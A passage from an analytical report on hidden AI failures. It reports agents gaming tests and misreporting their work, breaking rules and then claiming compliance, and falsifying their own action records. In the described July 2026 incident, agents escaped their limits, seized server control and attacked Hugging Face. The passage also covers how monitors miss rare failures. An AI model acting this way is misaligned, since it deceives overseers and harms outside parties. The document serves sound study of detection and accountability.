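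Each agent did its own job properly, but together they made a decision that none of them had the authority to make. An auditor can discover this if the system keeps the three problems in the file and marks them as dismissed. If the system deletes them, the file is identical to that of an applicant who had only one problem. An auditor must give identical files the same verdict, so at least one verdict will be wrong. Better software or a cleverer auditor can't fix this, and Kurady and colleagues call detection here impossible in principle.

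That is true of the insurer's file, but other copies may exist. The broker who submitted the application probably still has the original documents, and comparing them with the insurer's file would reveal the problems missing from the file. The evidence is completely lost only when nobody else holds a copy, which is normal for a model used inside one company. Kurady and colleagues make a conceptual argument with invented cases, so their paper doesn't show how often companies lose evidence this way.

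Summaries can destroy evidence too. In another of their examples, a $180,000 insurance loss "under investigation" becomes a $180,000 loss by the time a human reviewer sees it. The number is still correct, but the reviewer no longer has a reason to ask about it. Summaries of an AI system's activity can drop qualifiers in the same way, and the systems increasingly write those summaries themselves.

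### What AI agents report about their own violations

Two experiments from 2026 compared what agents did with what they reported afterwards. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a correct program would fail it and an honest agent would have to say so. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the contradictory one. They could check this from the code, without relying on the agent's account.

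Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 of the 840 completed episodes. In 97% of those 467, the agent's reasoning mentioned the conflict between the test and the specification, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Roughly another 25% disclosed it partly, often in vague language such as "compatibility value". In 22% of cases, the agent wrote or implied that its program followed the specification. The other two models, both Claude models, never cheated and reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 episodes.

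The reports would be a poor way to compare models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus each cheated in 83 of their 120 episodes, but Kimi explained the conflict clearly 70 times and Qwen only 30. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained the conflict clearly. An overseer who counted clear admissions would rank Kimi as the worst of the three and Gemini as the best.

These tasks were somewhat unfair to the models, because the instructions told them to follow the specification but also said that the team would accept the work once all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification took priority and that the agent should report any conflict, the models didn't cheat in any of 280 further episodes. So some of the cheating may have been a reasonable guess about which instruction mattered more, but that doesn't explain why an agent would leave the guess out of its report.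 The analysis of the reports was exploratory. Two AI judges labeled the reports, and Ozer and Nti counted a label only when both agreed.

The rules were clearer in the other experiment, and the violations were more like those a company would worry about. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company and a hospital system. In each of the 97 scenarios, a rule made it impossible to finish the assignment properly. For example, a payment might still need a second signature. The agent could stop and report the problem or break the rule. To determine whether it had broken the rule, the experimenters checked the tool logs and the state of the server, which recorded what the agent did regardless of what it wrote.

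Agents broke rules found in internal documents 32% of the time. When the software told them to keep going until they had finished, the rate rose to 44%. An AI judge then read the final reports from 178 violations by agents under this pressure:

| Final report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
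| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |
| Disclosed the violation, with or without a justification | 67 | 38% |

In one case, an agent published a status update without the required approval, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. The sample included only cases where the agent had followed the rule without the extra pressure, so the shares may differ for violations in general.

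The six models that broke the rules much more often than the others were also less likely to admit it. They disclosed 24 of their 119 sampled violations (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). This resembles the negative correlation between harm and detectability that creates the gap between detection and harm-weighted detection, but here disclosure is linked to how often a model breaks rules. Neither experiment tested whether agents are less candid about more harmful violations.

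An agent's private reasoning seems to be much better evidence than its report. But Ozer and Nti, who were studying concealment, could see only summaries of GPT-5.6's and Gemini's reasoning, while the developers could see more. For a reviewer outside the company, the most useful record may be a log on a separate machine that the agent can't edit, like the one Lee and colleagues used.

### The July 2026 intrusion

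The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can depend on who holds which records. OpenAI published a technical report in August that traces the problem back to May, when agents in training first used a shared internal server to leave messages for one another. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have |
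| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff link it to a cybersecurity test but advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to signs that agents have gained administrator control of the shared server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
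| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert reveals unusual agent activity inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the attack, which an autonomous AI agent had carried out, and told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave on several occasions without realising that they had attacked another company. It took seven days after the break-in ended to recognise its agents as the attackers, four of them after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

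The two companies identified the source of the attack almost by accident. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face about them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so it might eventually have identified the source itself, but each company had evidence that helped explain what the other had found.

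OpenAI had records that could have led it to the problem earlier, and it acknowledges that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The agents wrote out their reasoning, and OpenAI already used automated monitors to read such reasoning, but mainly for internal coding agents, not for research runs like these. After the incident, it ran one of its existing review systems on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI now wants monitors to cover every run in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning.

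The July 19 alert concerned a different failure, in which agents had obtained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. It could have been just as serious, but it had no outside victim, and the public learned about it because OpenAI chose to describe it. The same is true of the message board in May and the alert on June 27. OpenAI had much less choice about whether to describe the attack, since Hugging Face had already published its disclosure and had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

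### What METR could examine

METR eventually received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. It concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its draft reports that this set had gaps, and OpenAI invited it back to examine a much larger one. To check the new set's coverage, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It estimates that the final transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. METR got this coverage, which is very good for an outside investigation, because OpenAI kept agreeing to requests it could have refused.

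METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. These falsifications were all small experiments and easy to spot. METR looked for larger ones and found none, but a successful falsification might not be visible in a transcript. According to OpenAI, the attempts at falsification that it saw never changed the records its graders and monitors end up reading. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI was describing different runs or another copy of the logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document addresses the discrepancy.

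Three people could not read all the material in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

OpenAI and METR describe the same events but attribute different motives to the agents. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking online for solutions to their test. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. It is much clearer from the records which agents were responsible than why they did it.

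The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the access that METR says a thorough investigation would need: the models, full transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received most of the transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident, even to its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded the training incidents in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards.

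### From disclosure to lawsuit

State attorneys general acted quickly to preserve evidence. In early August, 15 of them told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They still knew little about what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

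On August 24, Alabama announced a subpoena, described in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI and METR published their reports two days later. California served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators the roughly 50 incidents it had not made public. Legal pressure seems to have produced information that voluntary disclosure had not, although California still says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem.

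California's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications as evidence. Besides the admission about disabled monitoring, it cites a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise, as Boone reports. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May, June and early July seem to support that, but they probably look clearer now than they did to the staff on call, who had no reason to know that an attack on another company would follow.

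To win, California must prove a violation by the developer. The transcripts are strong evidence that the AI systems broke their assigned limits, which OpenAI doesn't deny. But they can't show what managers knew in June, or why the company restarted its tests on July 7, two days after finding that agents had taken control of a server. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. METR had no mandate to check that claim. Evidence on those questions would be in staff messages, meeting notes and people's memories, and unless someone from the company comes forward, California can get it only from OpenAI.

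## What incident records reveal about failures nobody recorded

California learned of about 50 undisclosed incidents because it had the power to investigate OpenAI. Researchers who study AI failures lack that power and depend on news reports, public databases and whatever developers publish. To show that severe failures are harder to detect, they need to estimate what the unrecorded failures were like, which they can't do by counting the recorded ones.

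### Six filters between a failure and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public incident database. The last column gives examples of failures that each filter might exclude.

| Filter | What has to happen | A failure that might stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | A training bug that leaves the usual measurements looking normal |
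| Attribution | Somebody recognises that an AI system was responsible | A loan refusal that the applicant blames on her credit history |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A failure whose logs the developer deletes after 90 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A containment failure that only the developer's staff know about |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A court case that only a local newspaper covers |
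| Scope | The incident fits the database's definition | A near miss, if the database lists only actual harm |

The chances of passing each filter multiply, so a moderate disadvantage at each one greatly reduces an incident's chance of being recorded. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of entering the database. If the chance at each filter is 50%, the overall chance is 1.6%. Someone who judged frequency by the database alone would think the first kind of incident was 34 times as common as the second, even if they were equally common.

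Severity can make an incident easier to detect and capture but less likely to be disclosed. A death, for example, attracts reporters but also gives the company more to lose by disclosing what happened. Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is more likely to be recorded if the victim speaks English and complains loudly. Among the least likely to be recorded is the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Such harm could be very large in total even if no single victim had much reason to sue.

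Databases also differ in whether they count near misses as incidents. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers supply with news stories and other reports, includes "near harm" and had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 9,218 incidents. It had a separate category, called hazards, for another 5,312 events that could plausibly have led to an incident. An analyst who downloaded only the OECD's incidents would leave out most near misses, including containment failures that happened to hurt nobody.

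Incident databases can miss nearly all of the failures that occur. The AI Incident Database has two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 on chatbots that mishandled conversations about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage data that there were 2.4 million mishandled conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that figure to users of all chatbots. They then multiplied by the share of responses that OpenAI's own tests graded as undesirable, which fell from about 60% to 8% over the two years.

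These estimates are rough and may be too high because OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations. But even if they are ten times too high, the database is a poor guide to both the level and the trend of harm. Its entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%. The estimated chance that a conversation was harmful fell by more than 40%.

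The cases missing from the database aren't a random sample, though. Both entries for 2024 were suicides. Newspapers report deaths much more readily than bad advice that nobody followed, so the database probably records the worst cases of this kind of harm most completely.

### Failures that set off no alarm

Bajaj found that 19 of 36 incidents were silent, but the sample can't really be used to test whether severe failures are harder to detect than mild ones. Bajaj took the incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and the press, and rated 81% of them critical or high in severity. A test would need many more mild failures for comparison.

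Court records could also contain a high share of silent failures because of how incidents reach court, even if alarms worked just as well for dangerous faults as for harmless ones. When an alarm goes off within minutes, engineers can often stop the failure before it does enough damage for anyone to sue, so silent failures are more likely to end up in court.

Bajaj also sorts the incidents by type:

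| Type of failure | Incidents | Critical or high severity | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 92% | 62% |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 85% | 40% |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 71% | 0% |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| Evaluation | 5 | 60% | 100% |

There is no clear link between the last two columns. Evaluation failures had the lowest share of severe incidents and were always silent, but they are silent by definition, because the measuring system itself is broken. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. The severity figures also seem to include some of the 14 synthetic cases that Bajaj added to fill gaps, since no whole number of incidents out of four gives 71%. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of the incidents into the same types, but that check didn't cover which ones were silent.

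Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a single system much more closely, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs using several language models and sent its owner the results. Over about eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had more than 4,000 automated tests. In one, an encoding error filled a file with error messages, and a language model read them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

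Wu then examined whether the system's automated audit, as it stood before each of 15 of these failures, would have caught the failure. The audit would have given partial warning of two and fully caught none. In 12 cases it had no check for that kind of problem. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audit would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

The score of zero is weaker evidence against the audit than it looks, because Wu's collection includes only failures that went unnoticed for a while and so leaves out everything the audit caught in advance. Wu's better evidence is about how the failures were found. In roughly 70% of cases, a person read the assistant's output and thought something looked wrong. The study provides little evidence about severity, because most of the damage was on the scale of a misleading news digest or a missing backup.

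### What developers' own monitors cover

Even a developer that keeps complete logs may have monitors that read only some of them. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, analysed 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from their rules, using documents published between February and September 2026. They borrow the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it means the crimes missing from official statistics, and give several examples of a first look that missed a lot:

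- OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. In one case, a model had been writing instructions to itself to conceal mistakes, and a monitor caught it six weeks later.
- Anthropic's first scan for cases in which Claude models had reached real outside systems during security tests missed one of four.
- Hugging Face's first automated scan after the July attack found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that it later recovered by copying the attacker's method of decoding them.
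- Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found traces of agents probing public websites in March 2026, two months before the earliest activity known until then.

If a monitor reads a random 20% of samples, its chance of catching a failure that occurs in *n* samples at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That chance is about 99% for a failure that occurs in 20 samples, but only 20% for one that occurs once. Partial coverage therefore finds common failures reliably but often misses rare ones, however severe they are, and tail failures are rare by definition.

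Unlike news stories and voluntary disclosures, a random sample lets an analyst estimate the total number of violations. If the monitor recognises every violation it reads, the analyst can multiply its count by five. The 18 incidents don't allow such an estimate, because each became public only after someone noticed the behaviour and chose to disclose it.

Only one source in the collection reports how many tests passed without incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access switched on and the developers' usual safeguards switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The 8% rate under those conditions is weak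 evidence about everyday use, but Lemieux and Abouzeid could not calculate a rate for any of the other incidents.

### Failures that users post online

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for failures that news-based databases tend to miss. They collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 and used language models to find screenshots and transcripts of AI systems deceiving users or working against their wishes. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents, only a small fraction of which were in the AI Incident Database.

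Most of the incidents did limited damage that users could repair, often by restoring files from a backup. But one coding agent deleted a service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. Another agent, which controlled a stock of cryptocurrency, gave about $270,000 of it to a stranger who had asked for a tiny amount. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophes, and in these data the incidents missing from the standard database were mostly minor, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

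But people can only post about failures they notice. If an agent lies to a user and gets away with it, the user has no reason to post a screenshot. Employees who see a failure at work may not be allowed to share it, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher but can't say by how much. Their monthly count rose from 65 to 319, which could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or more interest in posting about them.

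The evidence from users counts slightly against the hypothesis, but it comes from the setting where the hypothesis is least plausible, because a user who loses a folder has an obvious reason to complain. The failures of most concern happen on a developer's own computers, where there are no customers to complain.

### How other fields estimate what they miss

A low count of violations can mean good behaviour or poor monitoring. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, give the example of a division head who reports few breaches of the company's code of conduct. Headquarters can't tell from that number alone whether the staff are honest or the division head isn't looking for breaches.

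Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, accounted for violations that inspectors miss by modelling violations and detection together. Let *v* be the probability that a firm is breaking the rules and *d* the probability that an inspector notices if it is. The inspector then reports a violation with probability *vd*. An analyst can't separate *v* from *d* using one inspector's reports alone. But *v* depends on the firm and *d* depends on the inspector, so the analyst can learn about *d* by comparing what different inspectors find at similar firms.

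Suppose a tax authority gives two examiners 100 similar returns each, and the first finds problems in 40 while the second finds problems in 20. The second examiner is missing at least half of the bad returns. If the first examiner misses nothing, 40% of returns are bad, but if the first misses a fifth of the bad returns, 50% are. Both rates fit the data, so the analyst has to make an assumption about how good the best examiners are. Feinstein used this approach to estimate total evasion from American tax audits. His list of *Publications* also includes a paper on safety violations and inspections at nuclear power plants.

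An AI developer could copy the method fairly easily by randomly assigning agents' transcripts to different reviewers. Applying the method separately to mild and severe violations would show whether reviewers differ more in how often they find the severe ones.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a sudden increase in scrutiny to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. Regulators, investors and journalists also looked at those companies more closely. These changes could not affect whether the companies had already committed fraud, but they made past fraud more likely to be discovered.

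In a hypothetical example, investigators find fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies, and both groups commit fraud equally often. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all their fraud, normal detection catches one fraud in three. If it exposed only 80%, the true rate of fraud is 11.25% and normal detection catches about 27%. The comparison therefore gives the highest plausible detection rate and the lowest plausible share of hidden fraud.

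By this method, Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. In a 2014 draft, they put the figures at a quarter of frauds and one company in seven. The method depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is open to doubt given why the firm collapsed. Dyck and colleagues controlled for many differences between the two groups and got similar results.

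Their detection rate also varies with the definition of fraud. It is 29% for the kind of fraud auditors uncover and 52% for the kind of misconduct that leads to accounting enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission presumably pursues the more serious cases, so this weakly suggests that serious fraud is easier to find.

In *Price Fixing* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard examined how long 184 cartels prosecuted by the US government between 1961 and 1988 had lasted before the authorities caught them. If a cartel has the same chance of discovery each year, that chance is roughly one divided by the average time to discovery. They estimated an annual chance of 13% to 17%. At 15%, about one cartel in five would go undetected for ten years.

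All of those cartels had been caught, so Bryant and Eckard's estimate is best read as an upper limit. Cartels that were never caught would lower the average, but they couldn't appear in the data. Wu's study has the same problem. The longest that any failure in it went unnoticed was 60 days, but the study doesn't include failures that began while it was running and will go unnoticed for a year.

### Two detectors with the same blind spot

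Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later checking what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from two overlapping lists.

Suppose two detectors search the same AI systems for incidents. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, then its 30 incidents imply a total of 100:

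*N* = (40 × 30)/12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for the total is about 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is rarely true of AI incidents. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 100 that happened in public and 100 inside companies that told nobody. If both detectors read the news, they can only find the public ones. They still find 40 and 30 with 12 in common, and the formula still gives 100. The other 100 don't affect any of these numbers, so collecting more news stories would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about half the true total.

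Even a partial blind spot can make the estimate too low. If some incidents are easier than others for both detectors to find, the detectors' findings overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, so any total based on those two would be a minimum. If severe failures happen mostly inside companies, they would be the ones missing from that total.

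Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one detector picks up mainly dramatic events and the other mainly technical ones, the overlap is small and the formula gives too high a total. The total is also too high when an analyst fails to notice that two reports describe the same incident. Missing four of the 12 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. This is a risk with the OECD monitor, which groups stories over a four-day window and can list an incident twice if newspapers return to it later.

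The best remedy is a second detector that works differently from the first. METR did something similar when it checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board, a separate record that could reveal gaps in the transcripts but nothing about an agent that never posted.

### Could evidence ever count against the claim?

A critic could fairly complain that no finding would count against the hypothesis, since uncovering a severe hidden failure would confirm it and finding nothing could be taken to mean that the failures are very well hidden. Wu comes close to reasoning this way, admitting that the data leave out failures still undetected at the end of the study and then counting this in favour of the paper's thesis. Wu is right that the failures that go undetected longest are missing, so the true average time to detection is longer than the measured one, but the missing failures might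 all be trivial.

The other worry is that hypothetical disasters will distract from documented harm. Even if the estimate of 4 million harmful chatbot conversations is ten times too high, about 400,000 conversations with people in serious distress went badly in one year. A regulator who spends the year looking for hidden containment failures has less time to deal with these conversations. Until there is better evidence about hidden failures, the case for spending most of an enforcement budget on documented harms is stronger.

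The complaint is right about any version of the claim in which "hidden" means hidden from everyone forever. But detectability is the chance of finding a violation with a stated amount of inspection effort, so the claim predicts what should happen when that effort increases. At least four kinds of result would count against the claim.

The first test would be a thorough search of old records, the closest thing AI has to Andersen's collapse. OpenAI has said that it is reviewing petabytes of agents' activity logs, that this will take months, and that it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. Suppose 20% of the failures it already knew about were severe, and the review finds 100 more. If about 20 of those are severe, there is no sign of a link between severity and detectability. If 50 are, the hypothesis that severe failures are harder to detect is probably right for OpenAI, and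 if five are, it is probably wrong. Someone other than OpenAI would need to define "severe" before seeing the results. The roughly 50 undisclosed incidents would be a weaker test because OpenAI had already detected them, but they could show whether companies are less likely to disclose severe failures.

Planted violations would measure detection more directly. Wu broke parts of the assistant to test whether the audit would detect the faults, and found that 67 of the audit's checks had been running empty code for months and could never fail. A developer could plant 100 mild violations and 100 severe ones in a safe copy of its systems. If its monitors found 60 of the mild ones and only 15 of the severe ones, that would support the claim that more damaging failures are harder to detect, whereas finding 60 and 70 would be evidence against it. But people can only plant failures they have thought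 of, and 12 of the 15 failures in Wu's audit were of a kind nobody had thought of.

Capture-recapture can help test whether severe failures are harder to detect if the analyst separates incidents by severity. In the example with 40 and 30 incidents, suppose ten of the first detector's 40 were severe and the second detector found three of those ten. Its detection rate for severe incidents would be 30%, the same as for the rest. Ten incidents are too few to prove much, and both detectors could still share a blind spot that hides other severe failures. But the same result from several hundred incidents and very different detectors would be strong evidence that severe failures are not harder to detect.

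Finally, failures that risk a disaster should sometimes cause one. If investigators uncovered 3,000 containment failures, old and new, and none had led to a disaster, the chance of disaster per failure would very probably be below 0.1%. The three-class example assumed a 1% chance and 100,000 units of damage per disaster. At 0.1%, the expected harm of a class C failure would fall from 1,000 units to 100. Skipped tests and unsafe outputs would then account for more than two-thirds of the undetected harm, and inspectors would do better to look for those.

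## Setting penalties when some violations are harder to catch

The chance that a containment failure ends in disaster affects penalties as well as inspections. In the basic model, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, *h*/*p*. A class C failure has an expected harm of 1,000 and a 5% chance of detection, so its ideal fine is 20,000. If the expected harm is actually 100, the ideal fine falls to 2,000, which is still 20 times the ideal fine for a skipped safety test.

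### One fine for three classes

The table assumes that the developer pays for its AI systems' violations as well as its own.

| Class | Harm each | Chance of detection | Ideal fine | Expected sanction under a single fine of about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe outputs | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 13.5 |
| B: skipped or misreported tests | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 5.1 |
| C: unreported containment or security failure | 1,000 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.84 |

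The single fine in the last column is what an authority would choose if it knew only the averages. Dividing the average harm of 12.6 by the average detection rate of 0.75 gives about 17. The developer would then expect to pay 13.5 for an unsafe output that does 1 unit of harm, but less than 1 for a containment failure that does 1,000 units.

The authority could not see the problem from its accounts. In an average year it would collect about 1,400 units in fines, which matches the total harm, but 96% of the money would come from class A.

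A fine well below 20,000 can still deter class C. If a developer gains 100 by keeping quiet about a containment failure and the chance of detection is 5%, any fine above 2,000 makes reporting it the better choice.

### Punitive damages

American courts have a tool that can work like this multiplier. Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Compensation already covers *h*, so the punitive part is

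*h*/*p* − *h* = *h* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

For a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of liability, the penalty added to the $1,000 in compensation is $3,000. In the three-class example, the added penalty is 0.25 for class A, 70 for class B and 19,000 for class C.

When courts set punitive damages, they pay more attention to the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible the conduct was than to the chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) agrees with Polinsky and Shavell that this is a mistake, and would award punitive damages even for unremarkable conduct if the defendant had escaped liability before, whether by design or by luck. If an AI containment failure involved no malice but would normally have stayed hidden, this economic approach would support a large award, while a focus on reprehensibility might support none.

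The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. A defendant at that limit pays ten times the harm in total, which is enough to offset a 10% chance of liability but not a 5% one. The expected payment for a class C failure would be 500, half the harm. That would still deter a developer that gains only 100, as long as somebody sues.

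Polinsky and Shavell also warn that when a corporation pays punitive damages, the cost often falls on shareholders and customers rather than the employees responsible. They make this point about punishment, but the same problem could also weaken deterrence, because a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers a failure has little reason to care what the company will pay for it.

### Using the same multiplier for everyone

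Calculating a separate multiplier for each case is difficult, and few legal systems try. American antitrust law triples the damages instead. Tripling would give expected sanctions of 2.4, 27 and 150 in the three-class example, so the developer would expect to pay 15% of the harm from a class C violation.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, argues that the case-by-case multiplier is almost never necessary. In one of his examples, a firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5million, which lowers the expected harm by $10,000. If the chance of liability is 25% either way, courts have to multiply damages by four to give the firm a $10,000 incentive to take the precaution. If the precaution also lowers the chance of liability to 20%, a multiplier of two is enough, because with that multiplier the firm's expected liability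 falls from $30,000 to $20,000. If the chance drops to 5%, damages without a multiplier deter too much, and the right multiplier is 0.8.

These results depend on worse offences being more likely to be punished, which Craswell thinks is true in most legal systems. The hypothesis about AI failures reverses that assumption. Suppose the $6 million leak has a 20% chance of leading to liability and the $5 million leak has a 25% chance. With no multiplier, the firm's expected liability is $12,000 without the precaution and $12,500 with it, so taking the precaution raises its expected liability by $500. Tripling the damages raises that difference to $1,500. No uniform multiplier can solve this, because a larger one only strengthens the incentive to skip the precaution. A case-by-case multiplier still works, because it makes expected liability $60,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it.

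A uniform multiplier therefore encourages less harmful behaviour only if *p* × *h* rises with harm. It does in the three-class example, where the products are 0.8, 9 and 50. But if the chance of detection is inversely proportional to harm, *p* × *h* is the same for every violation, and a uniform multiplier gives the violator no reason to choose a less harmful one.

### Violators who cannot pay

The ideal fine for class C may also be more than the violator can pay. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A developer worth 19,000 could not pay the fine, even though the violation does only 1,000 units of harm.

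Suppose the most that a developer can pay, or that the law allows, is 500, and that the violation brings a gain of 100. The deterrence condition is then

*p* × 500 ≥ 100

so the probability of detection must be at least 0.2, four times its level in class C. If the authority can't achieve that, no available fine will deter the violation.

Lawmakers can sometimes tighten the rule instead. In Craswell's example, the rule limits the risk of a toxic leak. A firm that runs a 1.5% risk breaks a limit of 0.75% more obviously than a limit of 1%, so it's more likely to face punishment. This helps when inspectors can see the conduct but have trouble proving it was a violation. It does little for a failure that nobody outside the company knows about.

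Limited wealth also makes a developer indifferent to any damage beyond what it can pay for. In the earlier example, a class C failure had a 1% chance of doing 100,000 units of damage. A developer worth 5,000 would lose everything in that disaster, but it would lose just as much if the damage were only 5,000. Its expected loss is 1% of 5,000, or 50, so a gain of 100 is enough to make it accept the risk, even if investigators trace every disaster to its source.

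The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, however much damage the accident does. The paper nevertheless suggests certification linked to liability caps for AI developers, to encourage them to document their safety work. This could improve deterrence if the documents made violations much easier to find. For example, halving the maximum payment from 500 to 250 would double the detection rate needed to deter a violation that gains the developer 100, from 0.2 to 0.4.

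### Damages for near misses

If no developer can pay for a catastrophe, courts could make developers pay for the risk of one. In a 2024 article, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the developer should pay punitive damages for the risk it took, even if it did not act with malice or recklessness.

Suppose a quarter of class C failures do 10 units of damage to an outsider who sues and wins. Each failure also carries 1,000 units of expected harm from a possible disaster. An award of 4,000 in each successful case would cover this expected harm, since 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000, and a developer worth 5,000 could pay it. Its expected loss per failure would be about 1,000, compared with about 50 if it paid only for disasters.

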